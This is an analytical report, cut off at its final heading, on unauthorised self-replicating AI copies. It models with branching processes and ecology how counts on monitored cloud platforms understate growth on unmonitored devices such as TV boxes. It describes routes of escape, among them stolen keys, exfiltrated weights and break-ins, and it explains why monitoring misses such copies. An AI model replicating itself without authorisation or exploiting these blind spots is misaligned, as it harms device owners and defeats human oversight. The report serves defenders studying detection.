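# Misleading signals from monitoring only well-governed platforms while AI copies multiply elsewhere

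## What is counted, who counts it, and how the count can mislead

An unauthorised AI copy is a running instance of an AI system that nobody responsible for the computer has approved and that can start further instances of itself. Suppose a cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, finds and removes a few such copies each week. The number hardly changes, so the provider reports that it has the problem under control. Meanwhile, copies of the same system run on cheap television boxes, neglected servers and other machines that nobody inspects, where new copies appear faster than old ones vanish. The provider's count is correct, but its conclusion is wrong because the count leaves out those machines.

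The case is hypothetical, but researchers named the worry behind it in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called it "autonomous replication and adaptation". They meant the ability to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new challenges outside the laboratory. Their team later became METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Since then models have copied themselves between machines in controlled tests, and the hardware under discussion has shrunk from data-centre servers towards household gadgets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the feared outcome, "rogue replication", as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and runs without anyone's authorisation. On that analysis, no party could enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved.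 Such a party will usually be unable to count the whole population either, so it counts only the copies it can see.

### What a copy needs, and where it can find it

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as the deployment of a complete, working replica without human supervision. It lists what must be present on the new machine: the model weights (the learned numbers that determine how the system processes information), the application code around them, and the software environment in which both run. The replica also needs enough computing power to run the weights and a means of access, such as a login, a stolen key or a security hole. To last, it needs a way to survive restarts and password changes.

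A copy can meet these needs in several ways, and the way it uses largely determines who can notice it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes three. An AI system could steal paying customers' keys to a commercial model and use them to run more instances. The company that serves the model would then have the traffic in its logs and could cancel the keys. The system could also break into other people's computers and download an open-weight model, one whose weights are publicly available. Or it could copy its own weights out of its developer's systems and run them on outside servers. In the last two cases, the developer may have nothing to switch off, and whoever runs the machines has to detect the copies.

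Some people monitor their machines closely and others do not monitor them at all. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest models have to run in data centres, which makes it easier for developers to monitor them and shut them down. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that an intruder sending 100 gigabytes across a corporate network for every new host would be easy to notice. He expects that the self-replication researchers achieve in weakly defended test environments would fail under even moderate monitoring. His argument is good for corporate networks but much weaker for small models, or for devices such as a smart oven, whose owner keeps no traffic logs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be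 capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a research post from the AI company Anthropic, expect a replicator on such devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days, and hard to stop, because it would have no central point to shut off.

Even on one machine, it is not obvious what to count. Crawley and Tanaka count active systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model. In their scheme, a stolen file of weights adds nothing to the population until it becomes a running system that can help to add others, and a controller and its subagents count once if they act as one system. Nolan reports that Anthropic's researchers got one mid-sized model to run, slowly, by splitting it across 15 television boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone. An investigator counting compromised devices would record 15 in such a setup, but Crawley and Tanaka's scheme would count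 at most one copy, and only if it could also set up another.

### The terms

The terms below come from epidemiology and population biology. A copy that is still running one generation later counts as one of its own successors.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | One running instance of an AI system that can itself set up further instances without authorisation | A model on a hijacked server that can break into a second server and start itself there |
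| Type | The class a copy belongs to, here the sort of platform it runs on | "Cloud copy" and "television-box copy" are two types |
| Governed platform | A cloud or host that checks identities, keeps logs and removes unauthorised copies | A large cloud that verifies its customers and suspends suspicious accounts |
| Niche | A set of weakly monitored machines on which each copy leaves more than one successor on average | Unpatched television boxes on which ten copies become twelve |
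| Import, or spillover | A copy on a governed platform that was started from outside the governed platforms | A television-box copy uses a stolen key to start a copy in the cloud |
| Generation | One round of copying, from a copy's start to the start of its successors | At three days a round, a month holds ten generations |
| Local reproduction number | The average number of successors a copy leaves on its own sort of platform | Ten cloud copies leave two cloud copies: the number is 0.2 |
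| Level | The size of a count at one time | Ten copies in the cloud this week |
| Trend | The proportional change in a count from one period to the next | Twelve copies after ten: up 20 per cent |

### How one type can shrink while the total grows

In an invented example, each copy in the niche leaves an average of 1.2 successors there per generation, and one niche copy in a hundred also starts a copy on a governed platform. Governed platforms remove copies quickly, so ten copies there leave only two successors, and none of them starts a copy elsewhere. The example begins with 1,000 copies in the niche and ten on the governed platforms.

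One generation later, the niche holds 1,200 copies. The governed platforms hold twelve, of which ten are new imports and two are successors of the previous ten. After another generation, the niche holds 1,440 and the governed platforms about fourteen. After ten generations, the counts are roughly 6,200 and 62, and the governed platforms still hold about one copy in a hundred.

Now cut the imports off. The ten governed copies leave two successors, those two leave fewer than one on average, and the type soon dies out. By itself, then, the governed type is a shrinking population, and anyone who studied it in isolation would rightly say so. It persists, and even grows, because the niche keeps refilling it. Nor would perfect enforcement help much. If the provider removed all its copies tonight, the niche would still grow by a fifth in the next generation. (Mathematicians collect averages of this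 kind in a table, the mean offspring matrix, from which they can work out the growth of the whole.)

### Few seen, therefore few

Investigators who see few copies on governed platforms may infer that few copies exist anywhere. A low count on those platforms is good evidence of a low total if the system is so large that only a well-run data centre can house it, because governed platforms then include nearly every place it could run. This evidence weakens as capable models get smaller, because most of the additional machines that can host them are unmonitored.

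The count fails most obviously when the visible share is small. In the example, a provider sees ten copies out of 1,010. It can't estimate the total from those ten without knowing the share, which it could learn only by looking outside its own machines. The trend is more useful, since the visible count and the total both grow by 20 per cent a generation. But a rise from ten copies to twelve is well within what chance produces in counts of that size, and several generations may pass before anyone can tell the rise from noise.

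Removal counts stop showing even the trend once investigators are working at full capacity. They have to confirm that a suspicious account really runs an unauthorised copy before they remove it, and that takes time. A team that can confirm and remove forty a week will report about forty removals whether fifty copies are present or five hundred. A chart of removals then tracks the size of the team, and it can stay flat through almost any growth in the number of copies.

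Imports can hide how well local controls are working. Suppose two clouds each hold steady at ten copies. In every generation, the first receives eight imports and produces two local successors, while the second receives one import and produces nine local successors. The first cloud has excellent controls, and its heavy inflow suggests a large population somewhere else. The second has nearly lost control of its own machines, since its local reproduction number of 0.9 is just below the threshold of 1 at which copies would sustain themselves without imports. The count alone does not show that the second cloud needs to repair its own defences, while the first has little left to repair.

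An undercount could also lead an observer to expect a growing population to shrink. In the model in *Ecology of AI Agents*, copies can collaborate on break-ins, and larger groups succeed more often. This creates a critical size below which a population declines and above which it grows. With the parameter values that Crawley and Tanaka chose for illustration, a group of 16 shrinks and any group above about 463 grows. An observer who took ten visible copies for the whole population would place it well below the critical size, but the thousand unseen copies, if they worked together, would put it above. The model holds the mix of configurations fixed as the population grows and gives every copy the same chance of loss. The second assumption fails when some hosts look for copies and others do not.

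### Sources, sinks and misleading densities

Ecologists met the same problem with animals decades ago. In "Sources, sinks, and population regulation" (1988), the ecologist H. Ronald Pulliam divided habitats by their balance of births and deaths. In a source, births exceed deaths and the surplus moves out, while in a sink, deaths exceed births. Hull, Morzillo and Liu write in *Impact of a classic paper by H. Ronald Pulliam* (2011) that the paper's central message is that population dynamics change across a varied landscape and that populations in sinks persist only through inputs from sources. A naturalist who finds animals in a sink year after year may mistake it for good habitat. Pulliam concluded that the species at a study site may depend at least as much on the type and nearness of other habitats as on conditions at the site.

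In these terms, the niche is a source and the governed platform is a sink. Pulliam emphasized the case where the source produces a large surplus and the sink kills slowly, so most of the population lives in the sink. A governed platform removes copies quickly, so it is nearly empty. Both cases follow from the same accounting, and in both the number of residents is a poor guide to where the growth happens.

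Later ecologists distinguished true sinks, which empty when immigration stops, from pseudosinks, which shrink to a smaller, stable population. Deaths outnumber births in a pseudosink because immigrants have crowded it beyond what it can support. The distinction carries over well to AI. A cloud full of imported copies could be either kind of sink, and its operators would find out only when the imports stopped.

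Van Horne (1983), in *Density as a misleading indicator of habitat quality*, had already challenged the common assumption among wildlife managers that the density of a species in a habitat directly measures the quality of that habitat. Managers relied on density partly because surveys cost less than studies of survival and breeding. Van Horne gave examples in which the assumption fails, and predicted for which species and environments it would. Field evidence supports at least the warning. Vickery, Hunter and Wells (1992), in *Is Density an Indicator of Breeding Success?*, tested the assumption on three species of sparrow and found no clear correlation between high territory density and high reproductive success in any of them; grasshopper sparrows did best at medium density. Gilroy and Edwards (2017), in *Source-Sink Dynamics*, complain that applied conservation research still often relies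 on presence or abundance, although either can be a poor guide to how productive a population is.

Counts from a sink can still be useful. Jonzén, Rhodes and Possingham (2005), in *Trend detection in source-sink systems*, used a population model with random variation to find where an observer should count animals to detect falling reproduction in the source. The sink was often the most efficient place, though false alarms were always more likely there. The power to detect a decline from the sink also rose as the sink's own reproductive deficit grew. This is encouraging for governed platforms, where quick removal makes the deficit large and most of the copies present are recent arrivals. However, the study looked for declines rather than increases, and it did not consider limits on how many animals wardens can deal with each week.

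### What kind of evidence exists

Nobody appears to have observed AI copies multiplying in the wild. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka presented takeoff as a prediction made before any such event. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that no one had done this in the wild with locally run language models "as far as I know". Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed its own experiments had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices. O'Reilly's qualification matters because reports of intrusions come mainly from monitored networks, and a population confined to television boxes would be reported late.

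The available evidence is therefore indirect. Theory and model studies show what would follow from given rates of copying and removal, and statistical methods from epidemiology show when an observer could distinguish imports from local spread. Laboratory tests of replication show what AI systems can do when researchers set them the task, usually with some defences removed. Incident reports record real unauthorised activity by AI systems, but so far no self-sustaining population. The records of populations that did grow in poorly monitored places come from botnets (networks of hijacked computers under common control) and disease outbreaks.

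## Mathematical theory: why the visible population stays small while the total grows

A branching process is a mathematical model of a population in which each individual independently leaves a random number of successors, which then do the same. In a multi-type branching process, each individual belongs to a class that determines the probabilities of how many successors of each class it leaves. *Viral Evolution and Adaptation as a Multivariate Branching Process* (2011) applies the model to mutating viruses, and *Agent Based Simulators for Epidemic Modelling* (2022) applies it to epidemics. The model also applies to AI copies if the classes are the types of platform they run on. The numbers in the example below are again invented.

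### The offspring matrix

Suppose each niche copy leaves an average of 1.2 niche copies and 0.02 governed copies in the next generation, so about one in fifty starts a copy in a cloud. Suppose each governed copy leaves an average of 0.5 governed copies and 0.01 niche copies.

| One copy now | Niche copies one generation later | Governed copies one generation later |
|---|---|---|
| Niche copy | 1.2 | 0.02 |
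| Governed copy | 0.01 | 0.5 |

These four averages form the mean offspring matrix. Contador and Hanlon (2024) call it the reproduction matrix in *Sampling distributions and estimation for multi-type Branching Processes* and define each row as the expected offspring of one type.

As before, a surviving copy counts among its own successors. In *Agent Based Simulators for Epidemic Modelling*, every individual likewise dies at the end of a period but may "reincarnate" as a child of its own type or another. The 0.5 can therefore describe either a cloud that removes half its copies each generation before any of them multiplies, or one that removes every copy after half of them have each started one new copy. The expected number of copies is the same in both cases.

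To get those counts for the next generation, add up what each type contributes:

niche next = 1.2 × niche now + 0.01 × governed now

governed next = 0.02 × niche now + 0.5 × governed now

Multiplying the pair of counts by the matrix once per generation gives the expected counts any number of generations ahead.

### The growth factor and the settled shares

Suppose the population has reached a state in which both counts multiply by the same factor, λ, every generation. The governed count then satisfies λ × governed = 0.5 × governed + 0.02 × niche, which rearranges to

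governed / niche = 0.02 / (λ − 0.5).

The same step for the niche count gives governed / niche = (λ − 1.2) / 0.01. Both expressions describe the same ratio, so they must be equal, and therefore

(λ − 1.2)(λ − 0.5) = 0.0002.

The solutions are about 1.2003 and 0.4997. The larger is the dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which the whole population eventually multiplies each generation. At 1.2003, the population doubles about every 3.8 generations, or every eleven days if a generation lasts three days. Substituting this value for λ into the ratio gives 0.0286, or about 286 governed copies for every 10,000 in the niche. These fixed proportions are the stable type distribution, given by the left eigenvector belonging to λ. As a check, 10,000 niche copies and 286 governed ones lead to about 12,003 and 343 after one generation, a rise of about a fifth in each.

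The smaller solution, 0.4997, determines how long the starting mix matters. Each generation, any departure from the settled shares shrinks to about 42 per cent of its previous size, relative to the total.

Changing one average at a time shows which of them controls growth and which controls visibility.

| Change to the example | λ | Governed copies per 10,000 niche copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.200 | 286 |
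| Governed copies leave no governed successors | 1.200 | 167 |
| Niche copies start ten times as many governed copies (0.2) | 1.203 | 2,846 |
| Niche copies leave 1.5 niche copies | 1.500 | 200 |
| Niche copies leave 1.1 niche copies | 1.100 | 333 |
| Niche copies leave 0.9 niche copies | 0.900 | 499 |

If cloud operators cut local copying from 0.5 to zero, the visible population falls by about two-fifths, but the total population's growth rate, λ, barely changes. A tenfold rise in spillover makes the visible population ten times larger and also barely changes λ. Only the average amount of copying within the niche affects λ appreciably.

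The visible share is smallest when the niche grows fastest. Governed copies come from the niche as it was one or more generations ago, and the faster the niche grows, the smaller it was then relative to its current size.

*Supercritical multitype branching processes* interprets the entries of the right eigenvector as the long-term fertility of an individual of each type. In the example, a governed copy has about 1/70 of the long-term fertility of a niche copy, because its line of descent can last only through the one-in-a-hundred chance that it starts a copy in the niche.

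### What the Kesten–Stigum theorem adds

Expected counts are averages over many possible histories, but an investigator sees only one. A theorem that Kesten and Stigum published in 1966 links the two. Kurtz, Lyons and colleagues (1997) prove it with little more than the law of large numbers in *A Conceptual Proof of the Kesten-Stigum Theorem for Multi-type Branching Processes*. According to the theorem, as t increases, the count of each type in generation t, divided by λᵗ, approaches that type's share of the stable type distribution multiplied by a random number W, which is the same for every type.

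W reflects luck in the early generations. If the first few copies happen to multiply quickly, W is large and the population remains larger by that factor permanently. This luck does not change the long-run proportions. In the example, governed copies approach 2.8 per cent of the total whenever the population survives, whether it has a thousand copies at a given time or a million.

The theorem requires three conditions. First, the dominant eigenvalue must exceed one. Second, some power of the matrix must have only positive entries, which means that after some fixed number of generations, a copy of any type can have descendants of every type. The example meets this condition because all four averages are positive. The third condition rules out offspring numbers with extremely heavy tails. If L is the number of successors of a given type that one copy leaves, the expected value of L log L must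 be finite. Finite variance guarantees this, because L log L grows more slowly than L squared. If the third condition fails, W is zero and the population grows more slowly than λ to the power t. AI copies seem unlikely to violate it, because no copy can start more successors than there are machines.

The population settles into fixed proportions under even weaker assumptions. Athreya's *A Simple Proof of a Result of Kesten and Stigum* shows, without the L log L condition, that large deviations from these proportions become ever less probable in surviving populations. Kurtz and colleagues prove full convergence, again assuming only that the averages are finite.

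An investigator who knew all four averages could therefore calculate the total by multiplying the governed count by 36 once that count has settled. But two of the averages describe what niche copies do on machines the investigator does not inspect.

### From a thousand visible copies to five

The shares take time to settle, and until they do, the counts can be very misleading. Suppose an AI system first spreads inside a cloud, and its operators discover it when there are 1,000 governed copies and ten in the niche. The table gives the expected counts, rounded.

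| Generation | Governed | Niche | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 251 | 31 | 282 |
| 4 | 64 | 49 | 113 |
| 6 | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| 8 | 7 | 104 | 111 |
| 10 | 5 | 151 | 156 |
| 12 | 6 | 217 | 223 |
| 20 | 27 | 935 | 962 |

The governed count falls for ten generations, and at first it simply halves. It is the sum of two parts, approximately

governed in generation t = 999.3 × 0.4997ᵗ + 0.69 × 1.2003ᵗ.

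The shrinking part starts more than a thousand times larger than the growing part, so the visible count falls until about the tenth generation and then starts to rise.

The total starts rising before the governed count does. It reaches its low of about 90 in generation 6 and has risen by some 70 per cent by generation 10, while the governed count has fallen by 70 per cent over the same four generations. A cloud operator's chart for this period would look like the last stage of a successful clean-up. The imports barely change the governed count at this stage. Without them, it would be 31 instead of 33 in generation 5. Whether an analyst could detect that difference, and how long it takes to recognise the later upturn, depends on the noise in the counts. The governed count does not pass 1,000 again until generation 40, when the niche holds about 36,000.

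Enforcement in the clouds can delay growth at the start of an escape, even though it has almost no effect on λ. Before they die out, the 1,000 governed copies and their local successors start about twenty copies in the niche, twice as many as were there at the beginning. If the operators had removed all 1,000 at once, the niche would hold about 62 copies in generation 10 instead of 151, a delay of nearly five generations.

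### Platforms with no traffic, or traffic one way

Cloud operators receive a signal from the niche only because niche copies sometimes start governed ones. If that 0.02 were zero, the 1,000 governed copies would dwindle to about one after ten generations and then to none, while the niche would still reach about 150. Operators would then count zero copies, which is compatible with a total of any size. If traffic stops in both directions, the model splits into separate branching processes, as *Viral Evolution and Adaptation as a Multivariate Branching Process* points out for types with no links between them. An analyst then can't learn anything about one process from data on the other.

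When copies move from the niche to the clouds but not back, the model no longer meets the condition that every type can have descendants of every other type. Blancas, Fittipaldi and Hernández-Torres (2026) note in *The Q-process for the general mother-dependent multitype branching process* that without this condition, the surviving mix depends on which types can descend from the starting one. Here, a line that starts in a cloud dies out, while one that starts in the niche, if it survives, supplies both the niche and the clouds.

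Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, solves this one-way case exactly. Let each member of a growing source population leave a members of the source and c members of a sink, and let each member of the sink leave b sink members, with a above one and b below it. If the source starts at H₀ and the sink at U₀, the sink in generation t holds

U₀bᵗ + H₀c(aᵗ − bᵗ)/(a − b).

The ratio of sink to source approaches c/(a − b). With the example's numbers, this is 0.02/0.7, again about 286 per 10,000, so the small flow back to the niche barely changes the long-run ratio.

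Cadotte reverses these roles. The growing source is a company's authorised population of AI agents, and the sink consists of unauthorised copies that monitoring removes quickly. Each unauthorised line eventually dies out, yet the expected number of unauthorised copies grows without limit because the authorised population keeps producing new ones. Under these equations, the source could be a company's own licensed fleet rather than a neglected television box, and an investigator who looked only for weakly monitored machines would miss it.

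The total can grow even without a niche in which copies sustain themselves. In the model that Blancas and colleagues study, every line of descent that stays within one type dies out, but the population can still grow through offspring that change type. Suppose there are three types of platform, and each copy leaves an average of 0.9 copies on its own type and 0.15 on each of the others. The local reproduction number is then below one on every platform, and three operators could each correctly report that copies on their machines do not sustain themselves, while the total grows by 20 per cent a generation.

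### Small populations that die out by chance

A λ above one does not guarantee that a particular escape will lead to growth. Blancas and colleagues define their model's growing regime as one where the extinction probability is strictly between zero and one for every starting type. Contador and Hanlon rule out extinction by assuming that every individual leaves at least one successor, which cannot hold for a population of copies that can be removed.

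The risk of extinction depends on more than the averages. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent rare events, the line from a single niche copy in the example dies out 69 per cent of the time. With ten niche copies, all the lines die out about 2 per cent of the time. The line from a single governed copy dies out more than 99 per cent of the time, but the mixed start of 1,000 governed and ten niche copies dies out in fewer than one case in 20,000. Reproduction may well be more uneven, with most copies leaving no successors and a few finding many open machines. Under a geometric distribution with the same average of 1.2, the line from a single niche copy dies out about 83 per cent of the time, and all ten lines die out about 16 per cent of the time.

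This makes failed escapes less reassuring. If five single copies reach the niche on separate occasions, all five lines die out 15 per cent of the time under the Poisson assumption and 40 per cent under the geometric assumption, even though the niche can sustain growth. Chance also affects how many copies cloud operators see once a population is established. The expected number of governed copies in generation 10 is five, but the actual number could easily be two or nine.

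### A niche that fills up

The number of machines is finite, so the niche average of 1.2 must fall at some point. *A multitype Markovian branching process with one-type population size dependence* (Mehra and Taylor, 2026) analyses a population whose reproduction depends on the number of individuals of a single type. The paper applies this to a parasitic infection, in which the controlling type represents accumulated immunity. The population tends to grow below a capacity K and shrink above it. If niche copies are the controlling type, K is the number of them that the available machines can sustain.

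Mehra and Taylor prove that such a population dies out with certainty, provided that individuals of every other type produce the controlling type with at least some fixed probability. The governed copies' 0.01 would meet that requirement. However, eventual extinction is little help to defenders if it takes a very long time. For populations with a single type, earlier work that they summarise found that a population which takes hold can approach its capacity in a time proportional to the logarithm of K, then stay near it for a time that grows exponentially with K. Mehra and Taylor extend the result on rapid growth to several types under certain conditions. In the example, if growth continued at the same rate until the limit, the niche would go from 151 copies to a million in 48 generations, and a capacity ten times larger would take only another thirteen generations to reach.

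Once the niche is full, the governed count also levels off, after a delay. A niche that stays at 10,000 copies sends about 200 imports to governed platforms each generation. With a steady inflow, the governed population settles at the inflow divided by one minus its local reproduction number, here 200/0.5, or 400 copies. During growth there were 286 governed copies per 10,000 in the niche, so the visible count keeps rising for a while after the niche stops growing. A flat count would then correctly reflect a flat total, but 10,000 copies would still be running in the niche. Populations can also keep oscillating instead of levelling off, as Mehra and Taylor find under some assumptions about how immunity clears parasites. In such a population, a fall in the visible count may be only the low point of a cycle.

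### Growth that depends on numbers

Growth slows as a niche fills. Crawley and Tanaka examine the opposite case, in which copies that work together multiply more easily when there are more of them. They start with a model without collaboration. In each interval, every copy makes one attempt to add others, which succeeds with probability q and, if successful, adds κ copies on average. A fraction μ of the population disappears in the same interval. The population grows if κq exceeds μ. Its size doesn't affect the growth rate, because doubling the population doubles both gains and losses. This is a single-type branching process, and a niche that grows by a fifth per interval has κq − μ = 0.2.

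In the collaborative version all N copies work on a joint attempt, whose chance of success, p(N), rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka derive the rise from a picture of hacking as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so a group that doubles its effort gets only slightly deeper. They assume that effort grows in proportion to N and that each small gain in depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. The result is

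p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β),

where p_ref is the success rate at a tested size N_ref, and β measures the gain from collaboration. Growth begins where p(N) reaches μ/κ, which they call p_crit. Solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

The threshold of about 463 copies comes from a worked example where a group of 16 copies succeeds 10 per cent of the time, growth requires a 20 per cent success rate, and β is 0.035. At that value, doubling the group removes only 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures, so reaching the required rate takes about 29 times as many copies. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after W. C. Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

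The existence of a threshold is more credible than any particular value for it. To check the form of their curve, Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and sixteen agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the worked case unchanged, those two values give critical sizes of about 1,780 and 88, respectively. Each fit uses three data points, and the test did not involve establishing further copies.

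The threshold also depends on how copies coordinate. Crawley and Tanaka find that it rises from 463 to about 1,714 if useful effort grows more slowly than the group, as N to the power 0.72. If a communication bottleneck makes useful effort level off, the threshold in their illustration is about 550. If coordination costs come to outweigh the work that extra copies add, useful effort falls, and there can also be an upper limit. In their illustration of this case, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

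Much also depends on the assumption that a successful joint attempt adds copies in proportion to N, as when one shared discovery lets every member break into a machine of its own. If a success opened only a fixed number of machines, however large the group, losses would eventually catch up with additions and the population would level off. Machines and credentials are also always plentiful in the model, so it does not cover a niche near its capacity.

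Crawley and Tanaka's model assumes a fixed mix of configurations, so one average can stand for every copy. If the platform counts as part of a configuration, this assumption is reasonable for the two-platform example once the platforms' shares of the copies have settled. It fails badly during the first ten generations, when the governed share falls from 99 per cent to 3 per cent and the average chance of removal falls with it. The shares also keep changing slightly afterwards if collaboration makes the niche grow faster as it gets larger. As the niche average rises from 1.1 to 1.5, the settled number of governed copies per 10,000 in the niche drops from 333 to 200. The governed count would then grow more slowly than the total, and cloud operators who relied on it would underestimate the acceleration.

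## Mathematical theory: what the level and the trend of visible counts reveal

A cloud operator who counts unauthorised copies every week learns how many there are on the machines it inspects and how fast that number is changing. Under fairly mild conditions, the number on machines that nobody inspects changes at the same rate, but the operator's count is very weak evidence of how many copies those machines hold.

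### One growth factor for every type

In the two-platform example, the governed count would halve each generation without imports. With G governed copies and N niche copies, its growth factor is

0.5 + 0.02 × N/G.

Once the shares have settled, the niche holds about 35.014 copies for every governed one. The governed count's growth factor is then 0.5 + 0.7003 = 1.2003, which is λ. The governed count therefore grows exactly as fast as the niche, although most of its growth factor (0.7003) comes from the niche.

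The same holds for any number of types, because each type's count settles to a fixed multiple of λᵗ by the Kesten–Stigum theorem. If investigators find a constant fraction d of the governed copies, dividing one week's detections by the previous week's cancels d and that multiple, leaving λ. So a provider that finds a tenth of the copies on its own machines, which hold 3 per cent of the total, can still estimate the growth rate of the whole population.

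Meester and Trapman (2006) proved a version of this for epidemics in *Estimation in Branching Processes with Restricted Observations*. In their model, investigators detect each infected individual with a constant but unknown probability, and a detected individual soon stops infecting others. If the epidemic keeps growing, the ratio of each week's detections to the previous week's converges to the growth factor of the hidden population. Dividing all detections except the first week's by all detections except the last week's gives a steadier estimate. The error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the total number of detections, so halving it requires four times as many detections. In a simulated epidemic with a growth factor of 1.08, the estimate was 1.112 after 20 weeks and 1.082 after 50.

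The cancellation fails if d changes. Suppose investigators improve, and the fraction of copies they find grows by 10 per cent each week. If the population grows by 20 per cent a week, their count grows by 32 per cent. The cancellation also fails before the shares settle, as in the earlier example where the governed count fell for ten generations while the niche grew.

### Why the count does not give the niche's size

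The niche affects the governed count only through the number of imports it sends, which is its size times its spillover rate. A niche of 10,000 copies sends 200 imports each generation if one copy in fifty starts a cloud copy, and a niche of a million sends the same number if one in five thousand does. Both produce about 286 governed copies, growing by a fifth each generation, so size and spillover rate can't be estimated separately from the governed counts, even with a longer series.

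Counts from the unsettled period add a little. In the example, the expected governed counts in any three successive generations satisfy

G(t+2) = 1.7 × G(t+1) − 0.5998 × G(t).

An analyst with noiseless data could work out both coefficients, and from them λ and the smaller eigenvalue, 0.4997. But the niche's size appears in neither coefficient, because 1.7 is the sum of the two local averages and 0.5998 is their product minus the product of the two flows between platforms.

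An outside estimate of the spillover rate would solve the problem, and even a rough ceiling helps. If every ten niche copies start at most one cloud copy per generation, then 200 imports in a generation require at least 2,000 niche copies. The count gives no upper limit on the number of niche copies, because spillover could be arbitrarily rare.

Random variation in the counts offers another possible way to estimate the detection probability. Weekly detections vary partly because the population varies and partly because investigators miss some copies by chance. A chance miss affects only one week's count, whereas a burst of copying raises all later counts. Comparing the scatter over one week with the scatter over two can therefore separate the two causes, and Meester and Trapman show that under suitable assumptions this identifies the detection probability. However, the method is too slow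 to be practical. In their simulation, where the true probability was 0.4, it gave no usable estimate after 100 weeks, an estimate of 0.46 after 250, and 0.33 after 750.

Their real data came from the 1997 outbreak of classical swine fever in the Netherlands. For three stages of the outbreak, of eight to ten weeks each, with 101 to 160 detections, the simple ratio gave growth factors fairly close to those from a much more laborious method. For the last stage, with 51 detections in 30 weeks, the ratio gave 0.88, which indicates a shrinking epidemic, while the other method gave 1.19, which indicates a growing one. Meester and Trapman could not obtain a detection probability between zero and one for any stage.

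### Seeds, juveniles and adults

Ecologists can often count only some of the types in a population. *Inference for Partially Observed Multitype Branching Processes and Ecological Applications* (Larédo, David and Garnier, 2009) starts from a survey of some 300 populations of oilseed rape growing wild in central France, in which field workers counted young and mature plants but could not count seeds. With Poisson distributions, the counts identify the product of the average number of seeds per plant and the chance that a new seed sprouts, but not either number alone. Thirteen seeds per plant with half of them sprouting give 6.5 young plants, and so do 65 seeds with one in ten sprouting. The number of seeds arriving from outside likewise can't be separated from the chance of sprouting.

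Larédo and colleagues prove that four yearly cycles are enough to identify everything the counts can identify, and that further years only make the estimates more precise. The actual survey covered at most three cycles, one too few to estimate how many buried seeds survive from year to year.

Larédo and colleagues also simulated populations that break the Poisson assumption. Even when the variance of the number of seeds per plant was 1,000 times its mean, the average estimates stayed within 5 per cent of the true values. But individual estimates became nearly useless. For the product whose true value was 6.5, their standard deviation rose from 0.77 in the mildest case to 5.41. These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the fitting procedure often failed until the researchers treated two of the six unknown quantities as known.

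How much counts reveal about a population depends on which part of it is counted. *Parameter Inference for Partially Observed Branching Processes* (Baldassarri, Mandjes and Wang, 2026) studies a population of juveniles and adults. New juveniles either arrive from outside or are the offspring of adults. Each juvenile survives to adulthood with some probability, and adults live for one period. The three unknowns are the average number of arrivals, the average number of offspring per adult and the survival probability. If arrivals and offspring follow Poisson distributions and the population is stable, observing only the juveniles identifies all three. Observing only the combined total does too, although earlier literature had often suggested otherwise. Observing only the adults identifies just two products, the survival probability multiplied by the average number of arrivals and the survival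 probability multiplied by the average number of offspring per adult.

Suppose, for example, that 20 juveniles arrive each period, half survive, and each adult has 0.8 offspring on average. The population then averages 16.7 adults and 33.3 juveniles. If arrivals and offspring per adult both double while survival halves, the adult counts follow the same probabilities, but the average number of unseen juveniles doubles to 66.7.

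The juvenile counts carry more information than the adult counts because siblings arrive together. When few juveniles survive but each survivor has many offspring, later juveniles come in clusters. Their counts therefore vary more than when many survive and each has few offspring, even if the average is the same. The adult counts don't show this difference because offspring numbers are Poisson and random survival thins the clusters.

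If each import is an independent rare event, copies on governed platforms resemble the adults. Doubling the number of niche copies while halving the rate at which each one starts cloud copies would then leave the pattern of imports almost unchanged. If niche copies typically start cloud copies in batches, the counts would show the batch size, but not how many niche copies had started none.

The juvenile result is therefore less useful here than it sounds. It also requires a population that would not grow on average without arrivals from outside, and Baldassarri and colleagues leave growing populations to future work. They tested their main method, which uses the combined total, on simulated series of 100,000 observations. At one observation a week, a series that long would take about 1,900 years to collect, though a shorter one might be enough.

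*Existence and non-existence of consistent estimators in supercritical controlled branching processes* (Braunsteins, Hautphenne and Kerlidis, 2025) finds a similar limit for growing populations, even when the observer counts everyone. In the paper's model, a random control determines how many individuals get to reproduce, which in the simplest case is on average a fixed fraction of the population. Suppose removal leaves 80 per cent of copies able to reproduce and each of those leaves 1.5 successors on average. The population then grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, the same as if half could reproduce and each left 2.4. Population counts alone identify only the product of the reproducing fraction and the average number of successors. If the observer also records how many individuals reproduced in each generation, the two factors can be identified separately. For a cloud operator, that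 record would be the number of copies that got through each round of removal.

Detecting a source of copies outside a provider's platforms takes less information than estimating its size. *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) considers two groups of people, only one of which has good disease surveillance, and uses that group's cases to calculate the probability that the epidemic has reached the other. In an example run, the probability rises over time and eventually reaches one. A provider could similarly infer that an outside source exists from a steady flow of cloud copies that no local copy started, long before anyone could estimate the source's size.

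### How long growth takes to show

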